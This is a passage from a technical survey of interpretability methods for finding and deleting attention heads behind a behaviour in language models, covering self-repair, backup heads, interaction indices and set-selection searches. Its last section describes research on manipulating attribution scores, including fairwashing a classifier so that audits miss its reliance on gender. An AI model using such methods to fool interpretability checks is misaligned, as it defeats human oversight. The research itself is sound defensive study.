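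The interaction can be nearly as large as the effect itself. Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, one of the three name movers, is an example. Restoring it in a corrupted run (denoising) adds 2.575 to the logit difference, more than restoring any other head, but corrupting it in a clean run (noising) subtracts only 0.294. The interaction is −2.281, and the head ranks first by denoising but twelfth by noising. The heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. Restoring them in a corrupted run has almost no effect because later heads can't use their signal there, so all nine rank in the top 26 by noising but only one does by denoising.

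Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is at most

‖change in the component‖ × ‖change in its bypass‖ × maximum curvature,

where the curvature is that of the output as a function of the residual stream. Similar prompts therefore hide it. Swapping the two names in the indirect object task gave noising and denoising rankings with a correlation of 0.919. Replacing the names with three unrelated ones lowered the correlation to 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium to 0.15. Close agreement between the two directions may mean only that the prompts were too alike to reveal an interaction.

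A large interaction also doesn't show which other components are involved. Wang and colleagues documented eight backup heads, four of which behave much like name movers. All four have negative interactions with the rest of the model, but corrupting the name movers changed the noising effect of three of them by at most 0.02. Head 2 in layer 10 had an interaction of only −0.07, yet its noising effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers were corrupted, a relationship that only the joint test reveals.

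The joint test can also show that removing more components has a smaller effect. Corrupting the 26 heads of the documented circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68. When the circuit is intact, the other 118 heads contribute to the correct answer, since corrupting them lowers the difference by 1.44. When the circuit is corrupted, they push the output toward the wrong name, and corrupting them too raises the difference by 1.08. Someone editing the model therefore can't assume that deleting more components is safer.

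### The name movers and their backups

The backups in the same circuit are the best documented. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) zeroed the name movers and the eight backups, separately and together. On their prompts, the intact model's logit difference was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
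| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

The removal effects of the name movers add up almost perfectly within their own group, and those of the backups come close. The interaction is between the two groups, so it appears only in the row that combines them. Testing a top-scored set for additivity can therefore miss every substitute outside the set. The effects of removing a random set of eleven heads were roughly additive, so the number of heads removed does not explain the excess. After all eleven removals, about half of the logit difference remained.

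Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. It also occurs between whole layers. Thomas McGrath and colleagues observed this in the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model in 2023 and named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.

Gong and colleagues traced the compensation by measuring each head's direct contribution to the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. In the intact model, the name movers contributed 2.52, the backups 0.57 and the other 133 heads −0.77. Without the name movers, the backups contributed 1.68 and the other heads 0.39. The paper emphasizes the backups, whose contribution rose by 1.11, but the other heads' contribution rose by 1.16. Those other heads include two that normally push against the right name, so some of the repair could come from these two pushing less.

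### Conditional co-ablation

The name movers' backups were hard to find because Wang and colleagues had to guess which groups of heads to remove. Conditional co-ablation is a systematic search that starts from a set S of components already known to matter.

1. Run the intact model and record its logits.
2. Remove each other component u by itself and record how the logits change.
3. Remove all of S. The logits of this damaged model become the new reference.
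4. Remove each u from the damaged model and record how the logits change from the new reference.
5. Score u by the size of its effect in the damaged model minus the size of its effect in the intact model.

An effect's size is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. Even an important component scores zero if it matters equally in both models. The search takes two runs per candidate, or about six minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B on one GPU.

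Gong and colleagues prove that damaging the model can be necessary. Let b be a backup and n an irrelevant component, both with activation 1, and let the output be

z = z₀ + [q + (1 − q)b]w,

where w is the contribution that produces the behavior, and q is 1 when S is present and 0 when it is gone. In the intact model q is 1, so the bracket equals 1 whatever b does. The two components have the same activation, removing either changes nothing, and the output has zero slope with respect to both. Any score that depends only on these three facts must rate b and n equally. Once S is gone, the bracket equals b, so removing b destroys the behavior while removing n still does nothing.

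This argument applies to scores that consider one component at a time in the intact model. It doesn't apply to Shapley values, which average a component's effect over models with other components removed, or to methods that compare components with one another.

To test the method, they treated the three name movers as S and checked how highly the method ranked the eight documented backups among the remaining 141 heads. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so guessing gives 0.5.

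| Ranking method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Single removal, intact model | 0.603 |
| Best attribution method, intact model | 0.665 |
| Size of effect in the damaged model only | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Conditional co-ablation, matched wrong sets as S | about 0.40 |

To make the wrong sets a demanding control, the researchers chose the 16 out of 5,000 random sets of three heads that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the behavior and shift in the output. Removing these sets did not expose the backups, so the method's result depends on which components are removed, not just on how badly the model is damaged.

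A shortlist can still be inaccurate when the AUC is high. Only four of the eight backups were among the top eight heads, and six were in the top 20. The benchmark is also biased toward the method, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the name movers. To address this, Gong and colleagues used attention patterns and contributions in the intact model to define another reference set of five heads. On that set, the method's AUC was 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single removal.

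They also tested whether the top eight heads are responsible for the repair. After removing the name movers, they fixed these heads' outputs at their values from the intact model, so the heads could not respond to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they fixed the documented backups instead and 0.27 when they fixed random heads.

Two results weaken the case for conditional co-ablation as the only practical search. Ranking heads by how closely their activity rises and falls with that of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.93 without removing anything, although removing the selected heads matched the effect of removing the documented backups less closely. Conditional co-ablation's advantage over intact-model attribution also did not carry over to eight other models, where the researchers removed four induction heads, which continue repeated sequences,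 plus ten heads chosen by each method. Averaged across model families, conditional co-ablation's choices led to 6.70 times as much loss as random choices, compared with 6.86 times for the best intact-model attribution method.

### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that "backup" components, which appear to turn on when another component is removed, were already coupled to that component and often worked against it. On this view, the removal merely releases them. Complete removal compares only two states, so it can't distinguish a component that turns on after the loss from one that tracks the signal all along.

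The study therefore varied the signal gradually. Four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true or false, and each statement had a partner with the opposite truth value. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the preference for the right verdict. The experimenters set these core neurons to

a(λ) = m − λΔ/2,

where m is the midpoint between a neuron's activations on the two statements and Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the original. The dose λ is 1 in the normal model, 0 at the midpoint and −1 when the neuron has its partner's activation. Any fixed replacement value v corresponds to a dose of 2(m − v)/Δ. Zero and mean ablation therefore deliver a different dose on each pair of prompts, and the experimenter does not choose it.

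At each dose, the study measured how much a later component contributed to the right verdict, and fitted

E(λ) = own + γλ.

The constant is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the core neurons, and the slope γ is the coupling. For example, one neuron in Gemma-2-9B has a fitted constant of −0.33 on true statements and a slope of −0.73. It lowers the margin for the right verdict by 1.06 in the normal model and by 0.33 at the midpoint, then raises it by 0.40 at full inversion. In an ordinary ablation study, the neuron might appear to compensate for the removed neurons.

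Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these components, but weaker evidence for a straight line, because a gentle curve through the same three doses predicted the intermediate ones better. The experimenters chose components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the proportion with negative slopes is little evidence about the rest of the network.

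The true-or-false task uses one word of output and a single contrast, but the study also covered indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The experimenters varied the signal from two name movers, which have ten heads of the published circuit downstream of them. Seven of the ten followed the law, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope, −0.89, belongs to head 7 in layer 10, which suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict. The next steepest is −0.13. The paper acknowledges that it does not rule out a component that is inactive in the normal model and starts working only after an ablation.

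Some of the evidence for backups also fits the rival account well. Gong and colleagues also weakened the name movers in steps of a quarter and measured the average loss from removing one documented backup at each step. The loss was 0.047 before any weakening, then 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The backups therefore already contributed before the damage, and their importance grew almost linearly with it. This linear growth does not show that a component was opposing the behavior, because a head that helps a little at first, and helps more in proportion to the damage, also has a negative slope. For such a head, "released coupling" and "graded backup response" describe the same measurements.

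Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separate the two effects by following the direct contributions to the answer after removing retrieval heads, which copy the right name from the prompt:

loss at the output = contribution removed − suppression released − backup response − change in normalization.

Removing ten retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL triggered 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker suppression contributed 0.32, the net response of all other components contributed 0.51, and normalization made up the rest. When the researchers removed 20 or more heads, the other components contributed at least twice as much repair as weaker suppression did. Weaker suppression therefore explains only part of self-repair. This breakdown can't distinguish whether the other components respond in proportion or switch on, since either would count as a backup response.

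### What the dispute means for an edit

The dispute does not affect whether a particular deletion works. D(T) is the same whether the surviving components switched on or were always coupled to the deleted ones, and in either case leave-one-out scores can understate what a component does.

The difference between helpers and suppressors matters when an editor decides what else to delete. Deleting a helper along with its primary component weakens the behavior further, but deleting a suppressor can strengthen it. Some heads change roles when other components are damaged. In experiments by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, corrupting head 2 in layer 11 raised the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model but lowered it by 0.24 once the name movers were corrupted. An editor who saw only the head's score in the intact model would have had reason to leave it alone. Conditional co-ablation alone would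 not show which role a head plays, because it measures the size of an effect but not its direction. The editor also has to remove each shortlisted component from the damaged model and check that the behavior gets weaker.

The accounts also imply different results for edits that weaken a component without deleting it, as retraining may do. If compensation is proportional to the weakening, even a slight edit triggers some of it. If backups switch on only past a threshold, a small edit could look effective while a larger one has less effect than expected. Measuring the behavior with the component weakened by several different amounts would distinguish these cases for that component.

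A standing coupling might also let an editor look for compensating components without running the model. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* compared the direction in which the core neurons write with the directions that later components read. The alignment between these directions predicted how the couplings ranked by size, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. It did not predict their sign, so an editor could use it to shortlist components but not to decide which ones to delete.

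The amount of repair varies widely between models. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models after removing the same 0.5 logits of direct contribution from each. The model with 410 million parameters recovered about 0.55, slightly more than it had lost, while the model with 12 billion parameters recovered only about 0.12. One reason is that suppressors took away 25% of the smaller model's logit difference before the damage and only 5% of the larger one's, so the larger model had less suppression to release. The larger model still had useful backups, since preventing them from responding in a separate test raised its loss from 0.58 to 0.88. These results come from a single task, but they are reason enough to run the joint removals on the model that will be edited, because a smaller model from the same family may recover far more.

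## Choosing a set of components to remove

A joint removal tests a set of components that has already been chosen, usually by sorting components by score and taking the top k. This method assumes that the best pair to remove includes the best single component, that the best three include the best pair, and so on. That assumption can fail when components interact. Suppose A or B alone is enough to supply 1 unit of a behavior, and C adds 0.4 whatever else is present. The best single component to remove is C, which reduces the behavior by 0.4, because removing only A or only B has no effect. The best pair to remove is A and B, which reduces the behavior by 1. A single ranking can't produce both answers, because its top two components always include its top one.

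Trying every set is impossible, since there are about 770 trillion ways to choose ten of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. The practical alternatives differ mainly in how many joint removals they measure and in what they assume about the ones they don't measure.

### Fitting scores to random joint removals

The smallest change is to keep one score per component but learn the scores by removing many components at once. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) does this with a method called COAR (component attribution via regression). COAR removes a random 5% or 10% of the components, records the output on one example, and repeats this tens of thousands of times with new random sets. A linear regression then finds the scores whose sums best match the recorded outputs.

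The regression can be tested by using it to predict the effects of removing random sets of components that it was not trained on. For an image classifier with 22,720 filters, COAR's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the measured outputs, compared with 0.34 for sums of leave-one-out scores. The correlation fell when the test removed more components than the training had. For a smaller classifier, a regression trained on removals of 10% had a correlation of 0.74 when the test removed 10%, 0.70 at 12.5% and 0.68 at 15%.

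Scores that predict outputs well on random sets can still lead to a bad choice of components to remove. In the five-component example, where A1 and A2 form one route and B1, B2 and B3 form another, suppose each component is missing half the time. The best additive fit gives each A a score of 0.44 and each B a score of 0.19. Its predictions have a correlation of 0.74 with the true outputs, as high as COAR's on the smaller classifier. But it predicts that removing both As will lower the output by 0.88, when the true drop is zero. Changing the removal rate doesn't help, because if each component stays with probability q, an A scores higher than a B by q − q², which is positive for every q strictly between 0 and 1.

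The held-out test has to include sets like the one the editor plans to delete, such as the top-scored set and variations on it, because random sets seldom resemble that set. When each run removes a random 5% of the components, any given pair is removed together in only about one run in 400, so the regression has little data on how that pair interacts.

Shah and colleagues removed the components that their scores identified. To make the classifier forget the class "chain-link fence", they calculated the difference between each filter's average score on images of that class and its average on other images, then divided the difference by its standard error. Deleting the eight filters with the highest values cut accuracy on the class from 66% to 20% and preserved overall accuracy. So additive scores can find a small set of components in a large network whose removal mainly affects one behavior,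 although part of the behavior remained here.

Some scores predict the effects of removing components even though calculating them requires no removals. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) observe that attention heads and MLP blocks both match their input against stored or computed keys. They score a component by how much its output shifts those matches in all later heads, or in all later MLP blocks. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, they then subtracted one component's output from what the later heads or blocks read, and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. Within a layer, the scores and the measured damage had an average rank correlation of 0.86 for attention and 0.90 for MLP blocks. Across five Pythia models, the correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.96.

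These results are good evidence that a score that takes little compute to calculate can rank single removals by the damage they do. They provide little evidence about sets, because each of the 156 knockouts cut off only one component. The experimenters also chose five components per layer to span the range of scores, and components that differ widely are easier to rank than typical ones. They measured damage to general text prediction. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, components in the first layer scored highly whether or not a name was repeated. Chen and colleagues warn that a component can make a large contribution without being causally necessary.

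### Measuring which components interact

If additive scores fail the held-out test, the next step is to score groups as well. The Harsanyi dividends d(G), the value each group adds beyond the smaller groups inside it, do this completely. But there are 2^n − 1 of them, so researchers usually summarize them with one number per pair. The Shapley interaction index is the best-known summary. It averages the joint contribution of i and j, beyond their separate contributions, over sets S that contain neither:

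φ_ij = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ].

In terms of dividends, φ_ij is the sum of d(G) / (|G| − 1) over all groups G that contain both i and j. A positive index suggests that i and j are complements, and a negative one suggests that they are substitutes. The interaction I(a, b) between removal effects has the opposite sign, because it measures loss.

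In the five-component example, the dividends of 1, 1 and −1 (for the A group, the B group and all five together) give these values:

- For A1 and A2, the index is 1/1 − 1/4 = +0.75.
- For two Bs, it is 1/2 − 1/4 = +0.25.
- For an A and a B, it is −1/4 = −0.25.

The signs of the indices show a grouping that the individual scores did not show. Positive indices link the As to each other and the Bs to each other, and negative indices between the two groups show that either group can replace the other. Removing any one component from each group therefore abolishes the behavior. The Shapley values of 0.30 and 0.133 would have led an editor to remove the two As, which belong to the same group.

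Other indices divide the same dividends differently. The Shapley-Taylor index, when computed only up to pairs, splits a larger group's dividend equally among all the pairs in it. The simplest alternative measures only the intact model, as in an ordinary joint removal test.

| Pair | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor index, up to pairs | Intact model only, −I |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | +0.75 | +0.90 | 0 |
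| Two Bs | +0.25 | +0.23 | 0 |
| An A and a B | −0.25 | −0.10 | −1 |

Here the joint removal test is the clearest guide because it is nonzero for exactly the six pairs that work. It fails when there are more than two routes. If any one of three components is enough for a behavior, removing a pair leaves the behavior intact, so the test returns zero for every pair. The Shapley interaction index is −0.5 for each pair, which correctly suggests removing all three.

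The index can also miss interactions. Suppose a behavior needs any two of three components, so removing one has no effect but removing two abolishes the behavior. Any two of the components are complements when the third is absent and substitutes when it is present. These two cases cancel, so the index is zero for every pair, just as it would be if the components didn't interact.

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single number per pair can distinguish synergy (complements) from redundancy (substitutes). The proof uses a function of three binary inputs that outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Fixing one or two of the inputs reveals nothing about the output, so only the group of three has a nonzero dividend, which is +½ when the output is 1 and −½ when it is 0. The Shapley interaction index gives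 each pair half of this, +¼ or −¼. The inputs cooperate in the same way in both cases, but the negative sign when the output is 0 would suggest that they are substitutes.

They also show that other indices, including Shapley-Taylor, give every pair a score of zero. This is true if the index goes up to groups of three, and the triple's score then records the whole interaction. If it stops at pairs, Shapley-Taylor gives each pair ±1/6. The theorem is therefore a reason not to report pairs alone. Aghilar and colleagues note that it concerns this function and others whose interactions begin at groups of three.

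They address this by reporting two numbers for each pair, the strongest synergy and the strongest redundancy found in any context. For the behavior that needs two of three components, both numbers would be 1. They applied the method to ten heads of the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, measuring all 1,024 subsets. Pairs made of an induction head and a head that suppresses the repeated name had an average synergy of 0.383 and almost no redundancy. Two heads that both detect the repetition had a redundancy of 0.226 and no synergy. The pairs of name movers averaged 0.272 for synergy and 0.165 for redundancy, and a single number would not have shown both effects.

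The two numbers are maxima over many contexts, so they tend to pick up noise, and a maximum may come from a context that the edit never creates. An editor who plans to delete T needs to know how each member behaves when the rest of T is gone and everything else is intact. Two numbers per pair are better than one for proposing sets, but the editor still needs to measure D(T).

### Estimating interactions in larger models

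Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, which form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples. Methods that compute an interaction index for every group of heads soon become impractical as the groups get larger. Sparse estimators assume that only a few interactions matter and search for those.

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that when an interaction among many parts is important, smaller interactions among some of those parts usually are too. Decision trees learn this kind of pattern well, so ProxySPEX removes random sets of parts, fits an ensemble of decision trees to the resulting outputs, and converts the trees into a formula with a few hundred interaction terms. It needs about a tenth as many model runs as its predecessor, SPEX, which used roughly 20,000 for 100 parts.

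With a formula for v, choosing a set becomes an optimization problem. Butler and colleagues use an integer program, a standard tool for yes-or-no choices, to find the r parts whose joint removal should change the output most. This replaces the ranked list, because the best three parts to remove may not include the best two. On text and images, removing the sets chosen this way changed the output more than removing those chosen by an additive model. They also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where it let them prune more heads than the additive model did. However, pruning aims to remove heads without doing harm, which is a different goal from abolishing a behavior.

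The formula is least reliable when only a few components are removed. ProxySPEX samples sets uniformly, so a typical sample lacks about half of the components. If someone plans to remove five heads out of a hundred, hardly any of the samples will resemble the edited model. Sampling smaller removals, as COAR does, would make the fit more relevant to such edits.

Some evidence suggests that estimating interactions between heads is not always worth the extra runs. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a sparse additive method with ProxySPEX on mathematics problems in Llama-3.1-8B. Zeroing the five heads chosen by the additive method with 300 runs damaged performance about as much as zeroing the five chosen by ProxySPEX with 500. But ProxySPEX searched only one group of three layers in this comparison, with a tenth of the 5,000 runs that Butler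 and colleagues had used for each such group in similar experiments.

A compromise that takes less computation is to check interactions only for components near the cutoff. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) do this for the features of a transcoder, a substitute network trained to reproduce a model's MLP blocks with units that are easier to interpret. They start from gradient scores, test each borderline feature with eight features that are safely above the cutoff, and move it up if it works well with them. When they kept only 50 features of one model, this step reduced the distance between the resulting predictions and the original model's from 1.33 to 1.22. At 200 features, the distance was 0.85 with or without this step.

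Their rule counts synergy but ignores redundancy, which makes sense for choosing which components to keep. Choosing which to delete requires the reverse, because the most useful components to add to the set are substitutes for those already in it.

### Greedy removal

Greedy removal instead searches for a set without modeling v. It deletes the component whose loss hurts the behavior most, measures all the remaining components again in the damaged model, and repeats until k are gone. Choosing ten of GPT-2 small's heads this way takes 1,395 runs per prompt. Like conditional co-ablation, greedy removal scores components in a model that has already lost some, so it can find backups that a single ranking misses.

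If the components are complements (v is supermodular) and no removal strengthens the behavior, then D(T) for the greedy set is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest loss that removing any k components could cause. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved the general result in 1978. With complements, each removal weakens the behavior less once other components have been removed. The separate effects of removing the best set's members therefore sum to at least the effect of removing them together, so at any step, removing one of them would close at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the largest possible loss. The greedy choice closes at least as much, so after k steps at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the initial gap is left, which is always below 1/e.

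Greedy removal has no such guarantee for substitutes, and it can fail completely. Suppose C contributes only 0.01 in the opening example. Removing A or B alone has no effect, so the greedy method removes C first and then either A or B, which are tied. Removing that pair reduces the behavior by 0.01, while removing the best pair, A and B, reduces it by 1. The ratio of the two reductions approaches zero as C's contribution shrinks.

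The failure depends on distractions like C. In the five-component example, all five components tie at zero, but whichever one the search removes first, the members of the other group then score 1, and the second deletion succeeds. In a real model, dozens of heads with small effects of their own can use up the budget before the search reaches the first substitute. Testing pairs at each step would solve the problem for two substitutes but not for three.

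The editor can also search backward, starting with every candidate removed and restoring them one at a time. Each component stays restored unless it brings the behavior back. In the five-component example, restoring in order returns A1, B1 and B2 and leaves out A2 and B3, whose removal is enough to stop the behavior. This takes one run per component and prompt, and the final set always stops the behavior on the tested prompts because every step checks this. If restoring a component never stops the behavior, the set also has no unnecessary members. It may still be much larger than the smallest possible set, and it depends on the order of restoration, so it makes sense to start with the components the editor least wants to delete.

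### Minimal sets and formal guarantees

Finding the smallest set to remove is much harder. For an all-or-nothing behavior, a removal works if it includes a member of every minimal sufficient set. The smallest such removal is called a minimum hitting set. Finding one is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time, although modern solvers often succeed. These solvers first need a list of the sufficient sets, and there may be exponentially many.

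Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, connect this problem to the search for circuits. They call a set of components a blocking set if removing it prevents any circuit from reproducing the model. If enlarging a circuit never makes it unfaithful, the smallest circuit is a minimum hitting set of the blocking sets, and the smallest blocking set is a minimum hitting set of the circuits. They also distinguish four meanings of "minimal" for a circuit.

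| Kind of minimality | What it guarantees | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is indispensable | About log n |
| Locally minimal | No single component can go | Up to about n² |
| Subset-minimal | No group of components can go | n, if enlarging a circuit never breaks it |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit exists | A hitting-set search, exponential in the worst case |

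A circuit can be locally minimal, meaning that removing any single component breaks it, and still contain components it doesn't need. In one example, a circuit adds three signals, two of which cancel. Removing either of the canceling signals alone breaks the circuit, so both look essential, but the circuit still works when both are removed.

Hadad and colleagues also certify circuits with a verifier, a program that proves statements about a network's outputs for a whole region of inputs. The verifier checks whether any input within a small distance of the chosen images could make the circuit's output differ from the full network's by more than a set tolerance. For a second certificate, it checks the circuit with the removed components' activations replaced by any combination of values they could take over such a region. On four image datasets, every circuit from the certified search met the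 first standard, compared with 9.5% to 46.5% of circuits from a search that tested only sample images. The certified circuits were only slightly larger, but each took 3 to 50 minutes to find, compared with less than a second for the other search.

These certificates show that a circuit is sufficient, but they don't prove that a removal works. They can still rule out some removals. If a certified circuit lies wholly outside T, and enlarging a circuit never breaks it, then removing T can't change the output by more than the tolerance on the certified inputs. To prove that a removal succeeds, a verifier would have to check that no input in the region still produces the behavior. So far the method works only on small vision networks, because verifiers can't yet handle large language models.

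### Learning which sets to keep

Gradient descent can search over sets in much larger models. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train one score per component. At each step, they draw a random size k, keep roughly the k components with the highest scores, blend the rest toward their activations on another prompt, and adjust the scores to better preserve the model's answer. This produces a single ranking intended to work for every set size. The method ranked first on the *MIB* benchmark's leaderboard, with 5.6 against 1.95 for the next entry.

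That measure is unbounded, and a circuit scores higher if it favors the right answer more strongly than the full model does, a flaw that Arora and colleagues point out. A more important problem for someone editing the model is that the training rewards sets that are good to keep. In the five-component example, the best pair to keep is A1 and A2 because they preserve the whole behavior, but deleting them has no effect on it.

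### JuntaLearner

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, train on removals instead. Their method, JuntaLearner, works as follows.

1. Give every candidate head a number that controls how likely the method is to select it. All the numbers start at zero.
2. Add random noise to the numbers and select the k heads with the highest totals. Repeat this to get a batch of sets.
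3. For each set, choose some later heads as "witnesses" and hold them at their activations from the clean run. This step is optional.
4. Replace the activations of the selected heads with those from a corrupted prompt, let the remaining heads respond normally, and measure how far the logit difference falls.
5. Use gradients to raise the numbers of heads that make the loss larger.
6. Reduce k in stages. For GPT-2 small, the sizes were 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1.
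7. Rank the heads by their gradients over the whole run, after rescaling each step and limiting the influence of unusually large values. The top heads form the proposed set of any given size.

Starting with large sets lets the method find heads that matter only together. The smaller sets that follow help separate the useful heads from those that were merely grouped with them. The method ranks each head by its effect in sets, but the result is still a ranked list, so it can't give both answers in the example of A, B and C.

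Witness pinning comes from the philosophical problem of the two rocks. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hits the bottle, the bottle survives whenever Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw counts as a cause again. In GPT-2 small, corrupting the name movers lowers the logit difference by 0.14 and corrupting their backups lowers it by 0.74, which makes the backups look more important. The average drops over runs with later heads pinned are 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

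Pinning measures a component's effect when nothing can compensate for its loss. A deployed model has no pinned heads, so scores computed with pinning can greatly overstate the effect of deleting a component. In the experiments, pinning all eligible heads lowered every measure of performance on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it made removals more selective but less effective. The default settings for all three models pin no heads.

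Vaidyanathan and colleagues judge the proposed sets by two measures of removal, in both of which the remaining heads are free to respond. "Kill" is D(T) / D(N), the loss from corrupting the chosen heads as a share of the loss from corrupting all of them. "Net" subtracts the average kill that the same heads cause on other tasks:

net = min(1, kill) − average of max(0, kill on each other task).

The experiments covered five tasks on each of the three models. Each measure was averaged over set sizes, with more weight on small sets. For kill and net, the sizes ran from 1 to about 25 heads. These are the averages over the 15 combinations of task and model.

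| Method | Kill | Net | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| JuntaLearner, one default per model | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Exact single-head scores, signed | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Exact single-head scores, absolute size | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Attribution patching of connections, signed | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
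| EAP-IG, signed | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.48 |

Matryoshka attribution nearly matches the leading methods on faithfulness but does much worse on both removal measures, as one would expect from its training. The default version of JuntaLearner did better than Matryoshka attribution on kill in 12 of the 15 combinations, but worse on faithfulness in eight.

The lead over exact single-head scores is very small. The tuned figure of 0.67 is the best result on the same measure from 24 to 76 configurations tried for each combination, and picking the best would raise the average even if the configurations differed only by chance. With one default per model, the lead on kill shrinks from 0.03 to 0.01, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the two methods comparable. They also chose those defaults by their scores on these tasks. Ranking heads by signed effect instead of absolute size was a much simpler choice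 and made more difference. It raised the kill of exact scores from 0.56 to 0.64, because ranking by absolute size selects heads that oppose the behavior for deletion.

The tie doesn't prove that interactions are unimportant, because the kill score is weighted so that more than 40% of it comes from removing the top one, two or three heads. Exact scores are the best possible guide to removing a single head, apart from differences between prompts, and substitutes have little chance to matter in sets of one to three heads. In the researchers' statistical model of their runs, training on shrinking sets beat training on single heads on all three measures and for all three models. But every difference was smaller than its standard deviation, so the direct evidence for learning from sets is also weak.

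JuntaLearner's clearest advantage is its speed on large models. Exact scoring takes longer as the number of heads grows, while JuntaLearner uses a fixed amount of training. On the slowest task for Llama-3.1-8B, training took 14 to 16 minutes and exact scoring took 97 minutes. On the two smaller models, training was two to eight times slower than exact scoring. For those models, an editor can expect about the same result from exact signed scores, and can use the time saved to run joint removals and a backward search to catch the substitutes that those scores miss.

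## Checking that scores are stable and specific

Suppose an editor has found a set of heads and removing them together eliminates the behavior on a hundred test prompts. Different heads might have scored highest on another hundred prompts, and the model might need the chosen heads for everything it does. A strong removal effect on one test set rules out neither possibility, so the editor also has to check that the scores are stable when the prompts change and that the heads are specific to the behavior.

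### Changing the scores without changing the predictions

Research on the stability of attribution began with scores for input features, such as the pixels of an image. Ghorbani and Abid (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, altered images too slightly for people to notice and without changing the predicted label, yet attribution methods, including integrated gradients, gave very different scores. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can even choose the new scores. Starting from an image x, they adjusted its pixels to minimize

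‖h(x_adv) − h_target‖² + γ‖g(x_adv) − g(x)‖²,

where x_adv is the altered image, h gives the scores, h_target is the list of scores the attacker wants, and g is the network's output. In one case, a barely altered picture of a dog received the scores of a picture of a cat. The attack worked on all six attribution methods they tried, and every image kept its classification.

Curvature causes this instability, and it also causes the errors of attribution patching. Images with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is always at right angles to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot. Dombrowski and colleagues recovered the original scores by calculating them on a smoothed copy of the network, in which a gentle curve replaces the sharp corner of each ReLU.

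Other researchers altered the model instead of the inputs. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) did this by retraining image classifiers, which reduced their accuracy only slightly. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) then proved that the outputs on real data need not change at all. Real data usually occupy a surface whose number of dimensions, d, is far smaller than the number of dimensions, D, of the space of all possible inputs. Training determines the classifier's outputs on that surface but not how they change away from it. So for any classifier, there is another that gives the same output on all real data and whose gradient matches any chosen list of scores to within a mean squared error of d/D, once the scores are suitably scaled.

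In the simplest example, a bank's model gives an applicant's gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds a third input, tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income. Because 0.4 × income − tax is zero for every applicant, the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity to the model without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, which makes gender look negligible.

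Attribution scores for language models can be manipulated too. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) merged text models with a second network built to dominate their gradients. The scores then highlighted the first word or common words like "the", while the predictions stayed similar. Methods that don't use gradients are also vulnerable. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) attacked SHAP's Shapley values in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*.

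### From input features to components

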